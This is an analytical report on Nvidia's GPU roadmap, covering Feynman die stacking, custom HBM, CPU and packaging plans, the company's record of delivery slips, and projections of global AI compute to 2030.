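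Stacking also fits more silicon into a package without widening it. Four dies in two stacks would take up about as much room as Rubin's two dies. The four-die Rubin Ultra needed a much larger package, and analysts blame packaging problems for its reported cancellation. Stacking may give Nvidia another way to reach four dies, though the company hasn't said how many Feynman will have.

The main drawback of stacking dies is heat. According to heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026), chipmakers haven't yet found a way to cool the lower dies that works in mass production. Suppose a die runs 30°C hotter than its coolant. Coolant can enter a Vera Rubin rack at 45°C, which would put the die at 75°C. If Nvidia put a second die producing the same amount of heat underneath, twice as much heat would have to leave through the same surface. The difference would double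 to 60°C and the upper die would reach 105°C, too hot for most processors. The lower die would be hotter still, because its heat has to cross the upper die first. Nvidia could run both dies more slowly or use colder water, but colder water would often require chillers, which Vera Rubin can do without.

Powering the upper die is also difficult because current enters from the bottom of the package and has to pass through the lower die. A die that uses 700 watts at 0.7 volts needs 1,000 amps, and the vertical connections that carry this current take up area the lower die could otherwise use for circuits.

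AMD has avoided most of these problems in its Ryzen X3D processors because the die it adds is cache, a small, fast memory that gives off little heat. In newer versions, the cache is under the processor cores, so the cores are next to the cooler. AMD's MI300X, launched in 2023, is a closer precedent because it has GPU dies on top of dies that contain cache and input-output circuits.

According to heise and Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia will stack GPU dies in Feynman, but GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO reveals AI chips and Feynman platform for 2028* mentions only "die stacking". If the lower die holds mainly cache and input-output circuits, Nvidia can follow an approach AMD already uses in its products. Two layers full of Tensor Cores would be much harder to cool.

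### Custom HBM

In a standard HBM stack, the memory supplier designs the base die, and the GPU contains the circuits that control the memory. With custom HBM, the customer can design the base die and move some of those circuits into it. Suppose the circuits for each of eight stacks take up 15 square millimeters of the GPU, or 120 in total. Moving two-thirds of them to the base dies would free 80 square millimeters for more multiprocessors, which is 5% of the area of two full-size dies.

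heise describes a different arrangement, in which the customer moves control logic out of the base die and into its own GPU. A company such as TSMC can then make those circuits on a logic process. This could save space overall, but it would take up area on the GPU instead of freeing it. Nvidia hasn't said which arrangement it will use.

Nvidia also hasn't said which generation Feynman's memory will be based on. In March 2025, TweakTown's *NVIDIA unveils next-gen Feynman GPU In GTC 2025 roadmap* (2025) stated that Feynman would use HBM5, although Nvidia's slide didn't name a version. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) described a customizable form of HBM4E as more likely. Jon Peddie Research allows for either.

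Tom's Hardware also expects Feynman to have more than a terabyte of memory per package. It wrote this when Nvidia still planned a terabyte for Rubin Ultra, in 16 stacks of 64 gigabytes, the most a stack can hold under the HBM4 standard. If Feynman has only eight stacks, as Rubin does, each would have to hold about 128 gigabytes to reach that total. Feynman could therefore have much less than a terabyte unless Nvidia uses a larger package or suppliers make much denser stacks.

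Custom memory could also make the supply problem worse. Nvidia can buy standard HBM4 from three companies that all follow the same specification. If Nvidia used its own base die, it would have to make sure that each company's memory dies work with that die, or depend on fewer suppliers. If Rubin Ultra uses NVHBM, as Shaik reported, Nvidia may learn before Feynman whether custom memory makes supply harder.

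### Hybrid bonding and the memory schedule

Today's HBM stacks have tiny solder bumps between their layers. Hybrid bonding removes the bumps and joins the copper contacts of neighboring dies directly, so the contacts can be much closer together. A square millimeter fits 625 contacts at a spacing of 40 micrometers and 10,000 at a spacing of 10 micrometers.

Without the bumps, a stack can also hold more layers in the same height. If each memory die is 35 micrometers thick and each row of bumps adds 10, 16 layers with bumps are 720 micrometers tall, while 20 layers without them are 700. Heat also escapes more easily, because the bumps and the filler around them conduct it poorly. But the surfaces have to be extremely flat and clean, since a speck of dust can hold two dies apart.

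Wccftech reported in 2026 that Samsung had delayed hybrid-bonded HBM to 2029, a year after Feynman's planned release, and its headline linked the delay to Feynman. If the report is right, the first Feynman GPUs will need either memory with ordinary bumps or hybrid-bonded stacks from another supplier. The delay doesn't mean that Feynman itself is late. TSMC already uses hybrid bonding for AMD's stacked processors, so Nvidia can stack its GPU dies without waiting for Samsung.

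Samsung's memory could instead go into a later version of Feynman. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) calls such a version likely, though Huang didn't mention one. If Nvidia keeps to its usual pattern, that version would come out in 2029.

### The Rosa CPU and the LP40

Rosa will have a new core called Rigel, which NVIDIA says will be faster than Vera's Olympus core but take up the same area. NVIDIA attributes the speedup to better instruction delivery, a larger cache in each core and more efficient memory handling. It hasn't said how much faster Rigel will be or how many cores Rosa will have.

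Tom's Hardware concludes that Nvidia has cut its CPU development cycle from four years to two, probably by adding a second design team. The dates in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rosa CPU To Feature Rigel "Arm v9.2" Cores* (Mujtaba, 2026) suggest a smaller change. Grace has been shipping since 2023, Vera followed in 2026, and Mujtaba expects Rosa in 2028, so the gap between releases shrinks from three years to two. Nvidia now plans a new CPU with each new GPU architecture, which it didn't in March 2025.

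AI agents give Nvidia a reason to do this. Suppose each step of an agent's work takes 6 seconds on the GPU and 4 on the CPU, where it runs code or searches files. A GPU three times as fast would cut the step from 10 seconds to 6, and the CPU would account for two-thirds of that time. A CPU with cores 1.5 times as fast would then cut the total to 4.7 seconds. More cores would let the CPU serve more agents, but they wouldn't speed up a step that runs on a single core.

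The Feynman platform will also have a new inference processor, the LP40, which Nvidia is developing with the former Groq team. Tom's Hardware reports that it will connect to the GPUs over NVLink. That should shorten each token's trips between GPU and LPU. Nvidia has other options for fast decode. According to 杨, Nvidia agreed in December to combine its GPUs with wafer-sized processors from Cerebras, another AI chipmaker, to speed up inference for agents.

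### Will Intel package Feynman?

Intel's EMIB, short for Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge, is an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Both CoWoS-L and EMIB connect dies through small silicon bridges, but EMIB has the bridges inside the substrate, so it doesn't need a separate wiring layer between the substrate and the dies. A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical connections through the bridges, which help bring power to the memory.

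Chip designers are interested in EMIB because CoWoS is scarce. According to *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026), TSMC had sold all its CoWoS capacity through 2027. Microsoft announced in November that it would use EMIB-T for its own chips (TechPowerUp, *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology*). Intel is still at an early stage of production. In December it said it had started making the first batches of a package about 120 millimeters on each side and had validated HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for packages of this class (GeekRadar, *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers*, 2026).

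The evidence that Nvidia will use Intel's EMIB packaging for Feynman is much weaker. Jon Peddie Research's account of the March keynote gives Intel a role, reportedly in packaging Feynman's input-output die. But Huang doesn't mention Intel when he discusses Feynman in the official transcript. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* says only that it "looks like" Nvidia will use Intel's packaging.

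In July, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* that Intel was about to win an Nvidia contract for both packaging and wafers. The claim came from an anonymous account on X that called its source "bulletproof". Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had just told investors that the company was spending more because it was confident in its customers, but he wouldn't name them.

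Nvidia and Intel announced in September 2025 that Nvidia would invest $5 billion in Intel, but this doesn't confirm the rumor. As part of the deal, Intel will build server CPUs with NVLink and PC chips with Nvidia graphics, but there was no order for Feynman. 杨 names TSMC and the packaging company Amkor, but not Intel, among the partners in Nvidia's plan to expand US production, though the list may be incomplete.

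A packaging order for Intel is more plausible than one for GPU wafers. Nvidia could have TSMC make the dies and send some to Intel for packaging. If Intel made the dies, Nvidia would need to redesign them for Intel's process. Intel-made dies would also conflict with reports that Feynman will use TSMC's A16, such as the Taiwanese supply-chain claims that PlayGround.ru's *NVIDIA Feynman* relayed in August.

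### Why performance figures are guesses

Nvidia hasn't published Feynman's computing throughput, memory bandwidth, power or price. The closest thing to a performance figure on the 2025 slide is the 204-terabit-a-second rating of a network switch, Spectrum-7. That is twice the capacity of one Spectrum-6 chip, but it doesn't indicate how fast the GPU will be.

Any performance estimate for the Feynman GPU depends heavily on its number of dies. At Rubin's dense rating of 17.5 petaflops per die, a package would have 35 petaflops with two dies, 70 with four and 140 with eight, before any improvement in the dies. Heat might force Nvidia to run a stacked package below full speed.

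Feynman's power use is also uncertain. heise suggests that it could draw more than 2,000 watts, but Kuo already puts Rubin's maximum at 2,300 watts. A customer planning a data center for 2028 therefore can't work out how many Feynman GPUs it will hold or how much cooling each rack will need.

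## How well has Nvidia kept its roadmap promises?

Nvidia has usually shipped its new data-center GPUs in the year it promised, and it did so with Vera Rubin. Its worst recent delay was with Blackwell in 2024, when both the packaging and the rack design were new. Its record is weaker on other roadmap products, such as optical switches and Rubin CPX.

### What counts as on time

A product passes several milestones between its announcement and its use in a data center, and it can be on time for one and late for another. After announcing a product, Nvidia gets the first chips back from TSMC and sends samples to customers. It then makes the first production shipment, which is the first delivery of finished products for sale. Volume shipments, at thousands of GPUs a month, come later.

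"Full production" is the least useful of Nvidia's terms. In May 2024, Nvidia said Blackwell was in full production, about six months before production shipments began. It said the same of Vera Rubin in January 2026, seven months before the first production shipment. On May 31, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production" and that production shipments would start in the fall. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on August 25 that Vera Rubin racks with Groq processors had entered full production. A day later, in Nvidia's results, Huang described Vera Rubin as "now in full production", but Verdict's summary of the same results described the platform as still "ramping into" full production.

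The January statement may have referred to chips, which still needed packaging, testing and rack assembly. For both generations, customers waited at least half a year after Nvidia first used the phrase.

The table below therefore uses the first production shipment where possible. If Nvidia promised a year or half-year, the slip is the number of months after that period ended. If it promised a quarter, the slip is three months for each quarter between the promised one and the actual one. Nvidia doesn't treat these dates as binding, and the May 31 announcement ends with a notice that the timing of products is "subject to change".

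| Product | Promise | Outcome | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Made in 2013, for about 2016 | Launched in May 2017 | At least 5 |
| Pascal | Made in 2014, for 2016 | Shipped in 2016 | 0 |
| H200 | Made in October 2023, for 2024 | Shipped in mid-2024 | 0 |
| B100 | Made in October 2023, for 2024 | B200 took its place | Replaced |
| "X100" | Made in October 2023, for 2025 | Rubin, the next architecture, shipped in August 2026 | 7, or 0 if Blackwell Ultra counts |
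| Blackwell GPUs | Made in May 2024, for May–July 2024 | Shipped in November 2024–January 2025 | 6 |
| Blackwell racks in volume | Made in May 2024, for August–October 2024 | Reached in February–April 2025 | 6 |
| Blackwell Ultra | Made in March 2025, for the second half of 2025 | Shipping by August 2025 | 0 |
| Vera Rubin | Made in March 2025, for the second half of 2026 | Shipped in August 2026 | 0 |
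| Rubin CPX | Made in September 2025, for the end of 2026 | Withdrawn in March 2026 | Canceled |
| InfiniBand photonic switches | Made in March 2025, for later that year | Moved to early 2026; first large deployment in November 2026 | Up to 11 |
| Ethernet photonic switches | Made in March 2025, for 2026 | In production by May 2026 | 0 |
| Kyber rack | Made in March 2025, for the second half of 2027 | Disputed | 0, or about 12 |

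The older entries show that a promise can change a lot before it is due. In March 2013, Huang presented Volta as the generation after Maxwell, with stacked memory that a GPU could read at about 1 terabyte a second. A year later, he put a new generation called Pascal in Volta's place and moved Volta back. Pascal arrived on time in 2016 with stacked memory, though at 0.73 terabytes a second. Customers therefore got the main feature of the 2013 plan in roughly the expected year, but at about three-quarters of the planned speed.

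The October 2023 slide was also only partly right. Nvidia delivered the H200 as planned. It presented the B100 in March 2024 as a 700-watt part that would fit existing Hopper servers, but then concentrated on the faster B200 and dropped the B100 without an announcement. The "X100" was a placeholder, so it is hard to say whether Nvidia delivered it. If it was meant to be a new architecture, Nvidia gave up on the slide's date for it within eight months, when the June 2024 roadmap put Rubin in 2026.

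### The Blackwell delay

When Nvidia launched Blackwell in March 2024, it said partners would have products later that year. In May, Huang told analysts that production shipments would start in the company's second quarter, which ended in July, and increase in the third, and that customers should have data centers running in the fourth.

In early August, The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by at least three months. Nvidia partly confirmed this in its results late that month. It said it had changed the GPU's mask (a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip) to improve yield, and that production would now ramp up in the fourth quarter. In October, Huang said the chip had worked but the flaw had kept yields low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault".

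SemiAnalysis traced the problem to warping in CoWoS-L packages, which Nvidia was using for the first time. According to the firm, Nvidia had to redesign the top metal layers of the GPU die and its solder bumps.

Fixing a chip's top layers takes much less time than fixing its transistors, because TSMC prints the transistors first. Suppose a wafer takes four months to make and the top layers take the last month. TSMC could hold unfinished wafers before that stage and finish them a month after the new masks arrive. If the fault had been in the transistors, TSMC would have had to start new wafers, which would have added four months.

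Nvidia made its first production shipments of Blackwell in its fiscal fourth quarter, from November 2024 to January 2025. That was two quarters later than Huang had said in May, but Nvidia could still say it had kept its original promise of 2024. Blackwell brought in $11 billion that quarter.

The racks then caused a separate delay. The GB200 NVL72 was Nvidia's first product to join 72 GPUs over a copper backplane, and it needed liquid cooling that many customers had never used. In November 2024, The Information reported that the racks were overheating and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. Nvidia said such changes were normal. In January 2025, The Information reported that large cloud companies had cut or postponed some orders because of overheating and faulty connections between chips.

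Suppliers had solved most of these problems by the spring. In May 2025, Kress said major cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 racks a week on average. That was probably their combined total, because three months later Nvidia said its factories were producing 1,000 racks a week in total, according to Alpha Spread's *Q2-2026 Earnings Call*. Either way, Blackwell racks were shipping in volume by then, about two quarters later than Huang had promised.

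Blackwell Ultra had no comparable delay. Nvidia promised it for the second half of 2025 and had started production shipments by August. Factories could switch to the GB300 rack quickly because it was so similar to the GB200. According to VectorShift, GB300 sales overtook GB200 sales in the quarter to October 2025.

### The Vera Rubin ramp

In June 2024, Nvidia scheduled Vera Rubin for 2026, and in March 2025 it narrowed that to the second half of the year. It then reported progress at almost every earnings call. In August 2025, it said the platform's chips were "in fab" and on schedule for volume production in 2026, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). By November, it had received the first silicon, and VectorShift's summary says initial testing was going well. In February 2026, Nvidia said it had sent the first samples to customers. Williams's *Nvidia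 Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp* describes this as the point where partners start testing in earnest.

Reports from May 2026 give different dates for the start of sales. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors, First Shipments Rolling Out In July*, cited industry sources in Taiwan's Economic Daily who said trial production would start in June and shipments to Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle in July. Kress told analysts that production shipments would start in the third quarter and continue to grow in the fourth, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). At the end of the month, Nvidia gave the date as "this fall".

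Part of the confusion comes from Nvidia's fiscal calendar. Its second quarter ended on July 26 (NVIDIA, 2026), so the "third quarter" ran from July 27 to October 25. A shipment at any time in that period would have met Kress's date.

Shipments started in early August, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* also dates the first racks sold for revenue to August. Nvidia met Kress's date and beat the start of fall by about seven weeks.

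August is the better-supported date for production shipments, but the July report may still have been partly right. Nvidia's Ian Buck said at the company's Washington conference on December 1 that customers got their racks only a month after Nvidia built the first production one, 박 reports. If customers received racks in early August, Nvidia built that first one in early July. Some trial racks could also have reached customers in July, though these would not count as production shipments. A Vera Rubin rack was working by then, because Roach (2026), in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, saw one running OpenAI workloads at an Nvidia laboratory.

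By late August, Nvidia said racks were operating at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to Verdict. Some of these could have been samples, because sales had only recently begun. Nvidia also had purchase orders from every major cloud company. Kress forecast that Vera Rubin would make up about 20% of data-center revenue in the quarter to October 25, which Tom's Hardware calculated would be about $20 billion.

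Nvidia reached or nearly reached that amount. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings* gives "nearly $20 billion" for the first quarter of production shipments. Vera Rubin made up 19% of data-center revenue, slightly below Kress's forecast, because total sales were higher than she had expected.

| | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| First samples to customers | May–July 2024 | February 2026 |
| Nvidia's first claim of "full production" | May 2024 | January 2026 |
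| First production shipments | November 2024–January 2025 | August 2026 |
| Revenue in the first quarter of production shipments | $11 billion | Nearly $20 billion |
| Share of data-center revenue in that quarter | 31% | 19% |

Nvidia calls Vera Rubin's ramp the fastest of any product in its history. That is true in dollars, but Nvidia's data-center business was three times as large as when Blackwell arrived. Blackwell made up a larger share of sales in its first quarter, despite its problems. Vera Rubin's revenue also reflects higher prices, so it doesn't show that Nvidia shipped almost twice as many GPUs.

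Nvidia hasn't published how many racks it sold in that quarter, but the revenue gives a rough upper limit. At Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million a rack, $20 billion would buy about 2,200 racks, or 158,000 GPUs. That is about 800 racks a month over the 12 weeks from early August. The real number would be lower if much of the revenue came from separate CPUs, networking or smaller systems, and higher if racks cost less than Bernstein expected.

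This estimate fits the next figure Nvidia gave. Buck said on December 1 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which 박 converts into 72,000 GPUs. If Nvidia had kept up that rate since the quarter ended, it would have shipped roughly 3,400 racks by then, or about 245,000 GPUs. Nvidia also ramped up earlier than planned, shipping tens of thousands of GPUs a month in the third quarter. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* had reported in May that Nvidia expected volume to build in the fourth quarter and shipments to increase through the first half of 2027.

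Vera Rubin has met its dates, but its output of 1,000 racks a month is less than a quarter of the 1,000 Blackwell racks a week that Nvidia was building in August 2025. Suppliers had been making Blackwell racks for about nine months by then, while Vera Rubin was only in its fourth month and Nvidia was still selling far more Blackwell.

### Did Nvidia meet its dates by changing the products?

In October 2026, Nvidia lowered the memory and NVLink bandwidth it had promised for Vera Rubin, eight months after the first samples and two months after the first sales. Williams notes that chipmakers have typically frozen their main performance and power targets by the time they send out samples. In May, Mujtaba had dismissed rumors of changes to the platform's design and specifications as wrong or out of date.

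The final product's memory bandwidth is lower than the figure Nvidia gave at launch but well above the March 2025 figure. Its NVLink bandwidth is 17% below what Nvidia stated on both occasions.

Nvidia still rates the rack at 3.6 exaflops, as it promised, but now describes that as a sparse figure. The gain over Blackwell Ultra that it advertised in March 2025 matches a comparison of 3.6 exaflops with the older rack's dense rating. Customers who took the 2025 figure as dense got 30% less computing performance than they expected.

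The lower memory requirement may have helped Nvidia keep its schedule, though Nvidia announced the cut only after shipping had started. If Nvidia has indeed halved the number of dies in Rubin Ultra and still ships it in 2027, that would be stronger evidence that the company gives up speed to stay on schedule.

Nvidia listed Rubin CPX among its quarterly highlights in November 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and withdrew it four months later. Most averages of product delays leave out canceled products, which makes a company that cancels them look more reliable than it is.

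### How AMD and Intel compare

Like Nvidia, AMD has kept most of its recent dates for AI chips but met one of them with a reduced specification. It began shipping the MI325X in the last quarter of 2024, within the promised year, but with 256 gigabytes of memory instead of the announced 288. It launched the MI350 series on time in June 2025. However, AMD had only individual GPUs and eight-GPU boards to deliver in those years, while Nvidia was also introducing a rack.

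Intel has done much worse than Nvidia. It planned to supply GPUs for the Aurora supercomputer in 2021 but didn't finish installing them until 2023. That year it canceled their successor, Rialto Bridge, and delayed the next product, Falcon Shores, from 2024 to 2025. In January 2025, it decided to use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip.

### How late Nvidia usually is

Four of the six GPUs with a clear outcome were on time (Pascal, the H200, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin). Volta was at least five months late and Blackwell six, so the average delay is just under two months. These figures exclude the B100, which Nvidia replaced, and the X100, which was never a defined product. Counting the X100 as seven months late would raise the average to 2.6 months.

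Nvidia has brought only three generations of NVL72 racks to market. Blackwell's reached volume about six months late, while Blackwell Ultra's and Vera Rubin's were on time. Blackwell's rack was a new design, and the other two reused most of it. Kyber is also a new design, so Blackwell's delay is the only precedent for it.

Nvidia's record with new technologies is too mixed for an average to mean much. Its Ethernet photonic switches entered production in the promised year. Its InfiniBand photonic switches missed their date by a few months going by Nvidia's revised schedule, or by almost 11 months going by the first large deployment. Nvidia canceled the original CPX before it reached customers.

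Nvidia's record also depends on how wide a release window it promised. It gave a half-year window for Vera Rubin and a full year for Pascal, which are much easier to meet than a single quarter. Blackwell GPUs would count as on time if their only target had been calendar year 2024. Promises made more than a year ahead have also been less reliable. Pascal and Rubin arrived in the years Nvidia had given about two years earlier, but Volta missed its date, and the X100 either missed its date or became a smaller upgrade.

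## How much AI compute does the roadmap imply through 2030?

Under the middle assumptions used below, the world's AI chips would have about as much computing power at the end of 2030 as 580 million H100s, up from about 50 million at the end of 2026. Nvidia's roadmap supplies only part of that calculation:

installed compute = sum over all generations of (GPUs delivered − GPUs retired) × throughput per GPU

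The roadmap gives the year each generation should arrive and usually its throughput, though not Feynman's. It doesn't include how many GPUs Nvidia will deliver or how long customers will keep them.

### Converting Rubin into H100s

Forecasters add up different chips by converting each one to a number of H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, bases this conversion on dense 8-bit throughput. Epoch chose 8-bit because it understands that the major AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. Other measures give very different H100 counts for Rubin. The last column of the table applies these measures to Nvidia's current rate of 1,000 racks a month.

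| Basis of comparison | H100 | Rubin | H100-equivalents per Rubin GPU | H100-equivalents in 72,000 Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0 | 290,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7 | 410,000 |
| Dense 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 640,000 |
| Dense 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 1.98 | 35 | 17.7 | 1.27 million |

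The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so the last row uses its 8-bit rate.

Epoch AI notes that the choice of number format usually matters little when comparing chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's throughput. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Rubin, however, is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so one Rubin GPU is worth 3.5 Blackwells to a developer who works in 8-bit but only 1.6 to one who still needs 16-bit. Memory bandwidth may be the better guide to decode performance.

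The rest of this section uses dense 8-bit throughput, so that its figures match Epoch's.

### Three ways to count GPUs

TSMC's packaging capacity gives an upper limit. By the earlier estimate, that limit is 8.7 to 13.9 million Rubin GPUs in 2027.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's GPU sales from its AI compute revenue, according to Epoch's *Methodology*. It splits that revenue among GPU models using Nvidia's comments, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. In recent years, compute has made up 80% to 85% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and networking the rest.

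The same method gives a rough count for the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, including about $20 billion from Vera Rubin. Of the remaining $87.6 billion, $70 billion to $74 billion was for compute. Epoch AI puts the price of a Blackwell Ultra GPU at $43,000, so Nvidia would have sold 1.6 to 1.7 million of them, equivalent to 4.1 to 4.4 million H100s. At Bernstein's rack price, Vera Rubin's revenue would represent about 158,000 GPUs, equivalent to another 1.4 million H100s. Rubin therefore made up about a fifth of data-center revenue but about a quarter of the compute.

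Price is the weak point in this method. Epoch AI's price figure dates from January 2026, and Nvidia may have charged more since then as memory became more expensive, in which case it sold fewer GPUs than the method implies. But an earlier test of the method was encouraging. Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, but he was counting dies, and each GPU has two. That makes 3 million GPUs, and Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million, about 15% fewer.

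A third estimate is based on power. Epoch AI says a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, because it also runs servers, networks and cooling.

| GPU | Rated power (watts) | Site power per GPU (kilowatts) | GPUs per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 710,000 | 0.7 million |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 | 2.8 | 360,000 | 0.9 million |
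| Rubin | 1,800 | 3.6 | 280,000 | 2.5 million |

Nvidia's own estimate of 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin GPU would raise the last figure to 3.5 million, but it assumes special power management.

The power method works well for a company that publishes its total capacity but not its number of chips. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's power into compute using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. That is 0.9 million H100s per gigawatt, about the same as the table's figure for Blackwell Ultra.

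In January 2026, Epoch estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is close to the combined rated power of the chips in Epoch's database, so whole data centers would need about 20 gigawatts. The result is 0.75 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, slightly less than for OpenAI, whose chips are newer than average.

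### Checking the methods against each other for 2027

Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. It raised this outlook from 70% in November because of stronger demand and more support from suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the current quarter, with no data-center compute sales to China. That quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only 4% from the previous quarter.

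The last three quarters of fiscal 2027 should therefore bring in about $342 billion. If the first quarter brought in about $80 billion, revenue for the year would be $422 billion, and 75% growth would take it to nearly $740 billion in fiscal 2028. Data centers now bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and the same share in fiscal 2028 would be $687 billion. That would buy about 5 million Rubin GPUs at Bernstein's price of $9.1 million a rack, and a million Blackwell GPUs at $50,000 each, including each GPU's share of the rack.

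Those 6 million GPUs are well within the packaging limit and would need about 21 gigawatts of new data-center power. Nomura forecasts a similar number, 5.4 million GPUs in 75,000 racks. If racks cost closer to $6.7 million, the same revenue would mean 8 million GPUs.

Nvidia's revenue could grow 75% without the company selling more GPUs. At the prices used here, it sold about 1.8 million GPUs last quarter, an annual rate of more than 7 million. It could sell fewer in 2027 and still deliver far more compute, because each Rubin GPU counts as 3.5 Blackwells.

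### Published forecasts

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI says growth was about sixfold in 2023, when customers rushed to buy H100s. It also found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but this isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The data include no Rubin sales.

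In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the surge of 2023, so the newer rate of 2.5 times a year is a better starting point for a forecast. Over the four years to 2030, the newer rate multiplies sales by 39, and the earlier one multiplies them by 119.

In Epoch's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than 8-bit compute, which rose 2.6 times. Newer chips are better at inference than their arithmetic ratings suggest, as the Endpoints benchmark also showed for Rubin. A forecast in H100-equivalents may therefore understate growth in the number of agents the world can run.

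Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modeled how fast the world's Blackwell racks could serve one open model, Kimi K2.6, and adjusted the results to fit 111 benchmark runs. It estimated that capacity was growing by 3.4 times a year and extended that trend to 2032, while token use appeared to be growing about tenfold a year. Growth of 3.4 times a year would multiply capacity by about 450 between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. For that to happen, chip sales would have to keep growing rapidly and each chip would have to keep improving for five years.

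The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has been fairly accurate so far, though slightly low. It projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That pace implies about 18 million at the end of 2025 and 41 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and its growth trend suggests about 50 million by the end of 2026.

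*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch, 2024) concluded that a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. A developer would need about 32 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate, to finish that run in 90 days. That is more than half of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2026, but less than 6% of the middle projection for 2030.

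Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world total for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their share grows by a third each year, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total. This could slow the growth of training compute, which has risen by a factor of four to five a year for notable models since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

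### A projection to 2030

The projection starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The fourth-quarter figures for that year in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to 4.5 million. If quarterly sales then grew at Epoch's rate of 2.5 times a year, companies would sell about 33 million in 2026. The projection uses a lower figure of 30 million in case growth is slowing, which brings total sales to 50 million by the end of 2026.

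| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs Nvidia delivers in 2027 | 5 million | 6 million | 8 million |
| Yearly change in deliveries after 2027 | −10% | +10% | +30% |
| Feynman's 8-bit throughput compared with Rubin's | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| First Feynman shipments | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Years each chip stays in use | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In all three cases, five-sixths of the GPUs Nvidia delivers in 2027 are Rubin and the rest are Blackwell. Rubin Ultra is assumed to have the same 8-bit throughput as Rubin because Blackwell Ultra was no faster than Blackwell in that format. Feynman makes up 5% of deliveries in its first year, five-sixths in its second and all deliveries after that. Other companies' chips add half as much compute as Nvidia would add if Feynman arrived on time, which is close to their share at the end of 2025.

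For 2027, the middle case works out as follows:

5 million Rubin × 8.8 + 1 million Blackwell × 2.5 ≈ 47 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia

Other companies add 23 million, for a total of 70 million.

| End of year | Low (million H100-equivalents) | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2027 | 105 | 120 | 145 |
| 2028 | 160 | 210 | 295 |
| 2029 | 210 | 380 | 770 |
| 2030 | 250 | 580 | 1,470 |

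The middle case grows by about 85% a year on average. That is much slower than in 2025, when the total tripled by Epoch AI's estimate. Even the high case is below Epoch's current trend, which would reach almost 2 billion H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2030.

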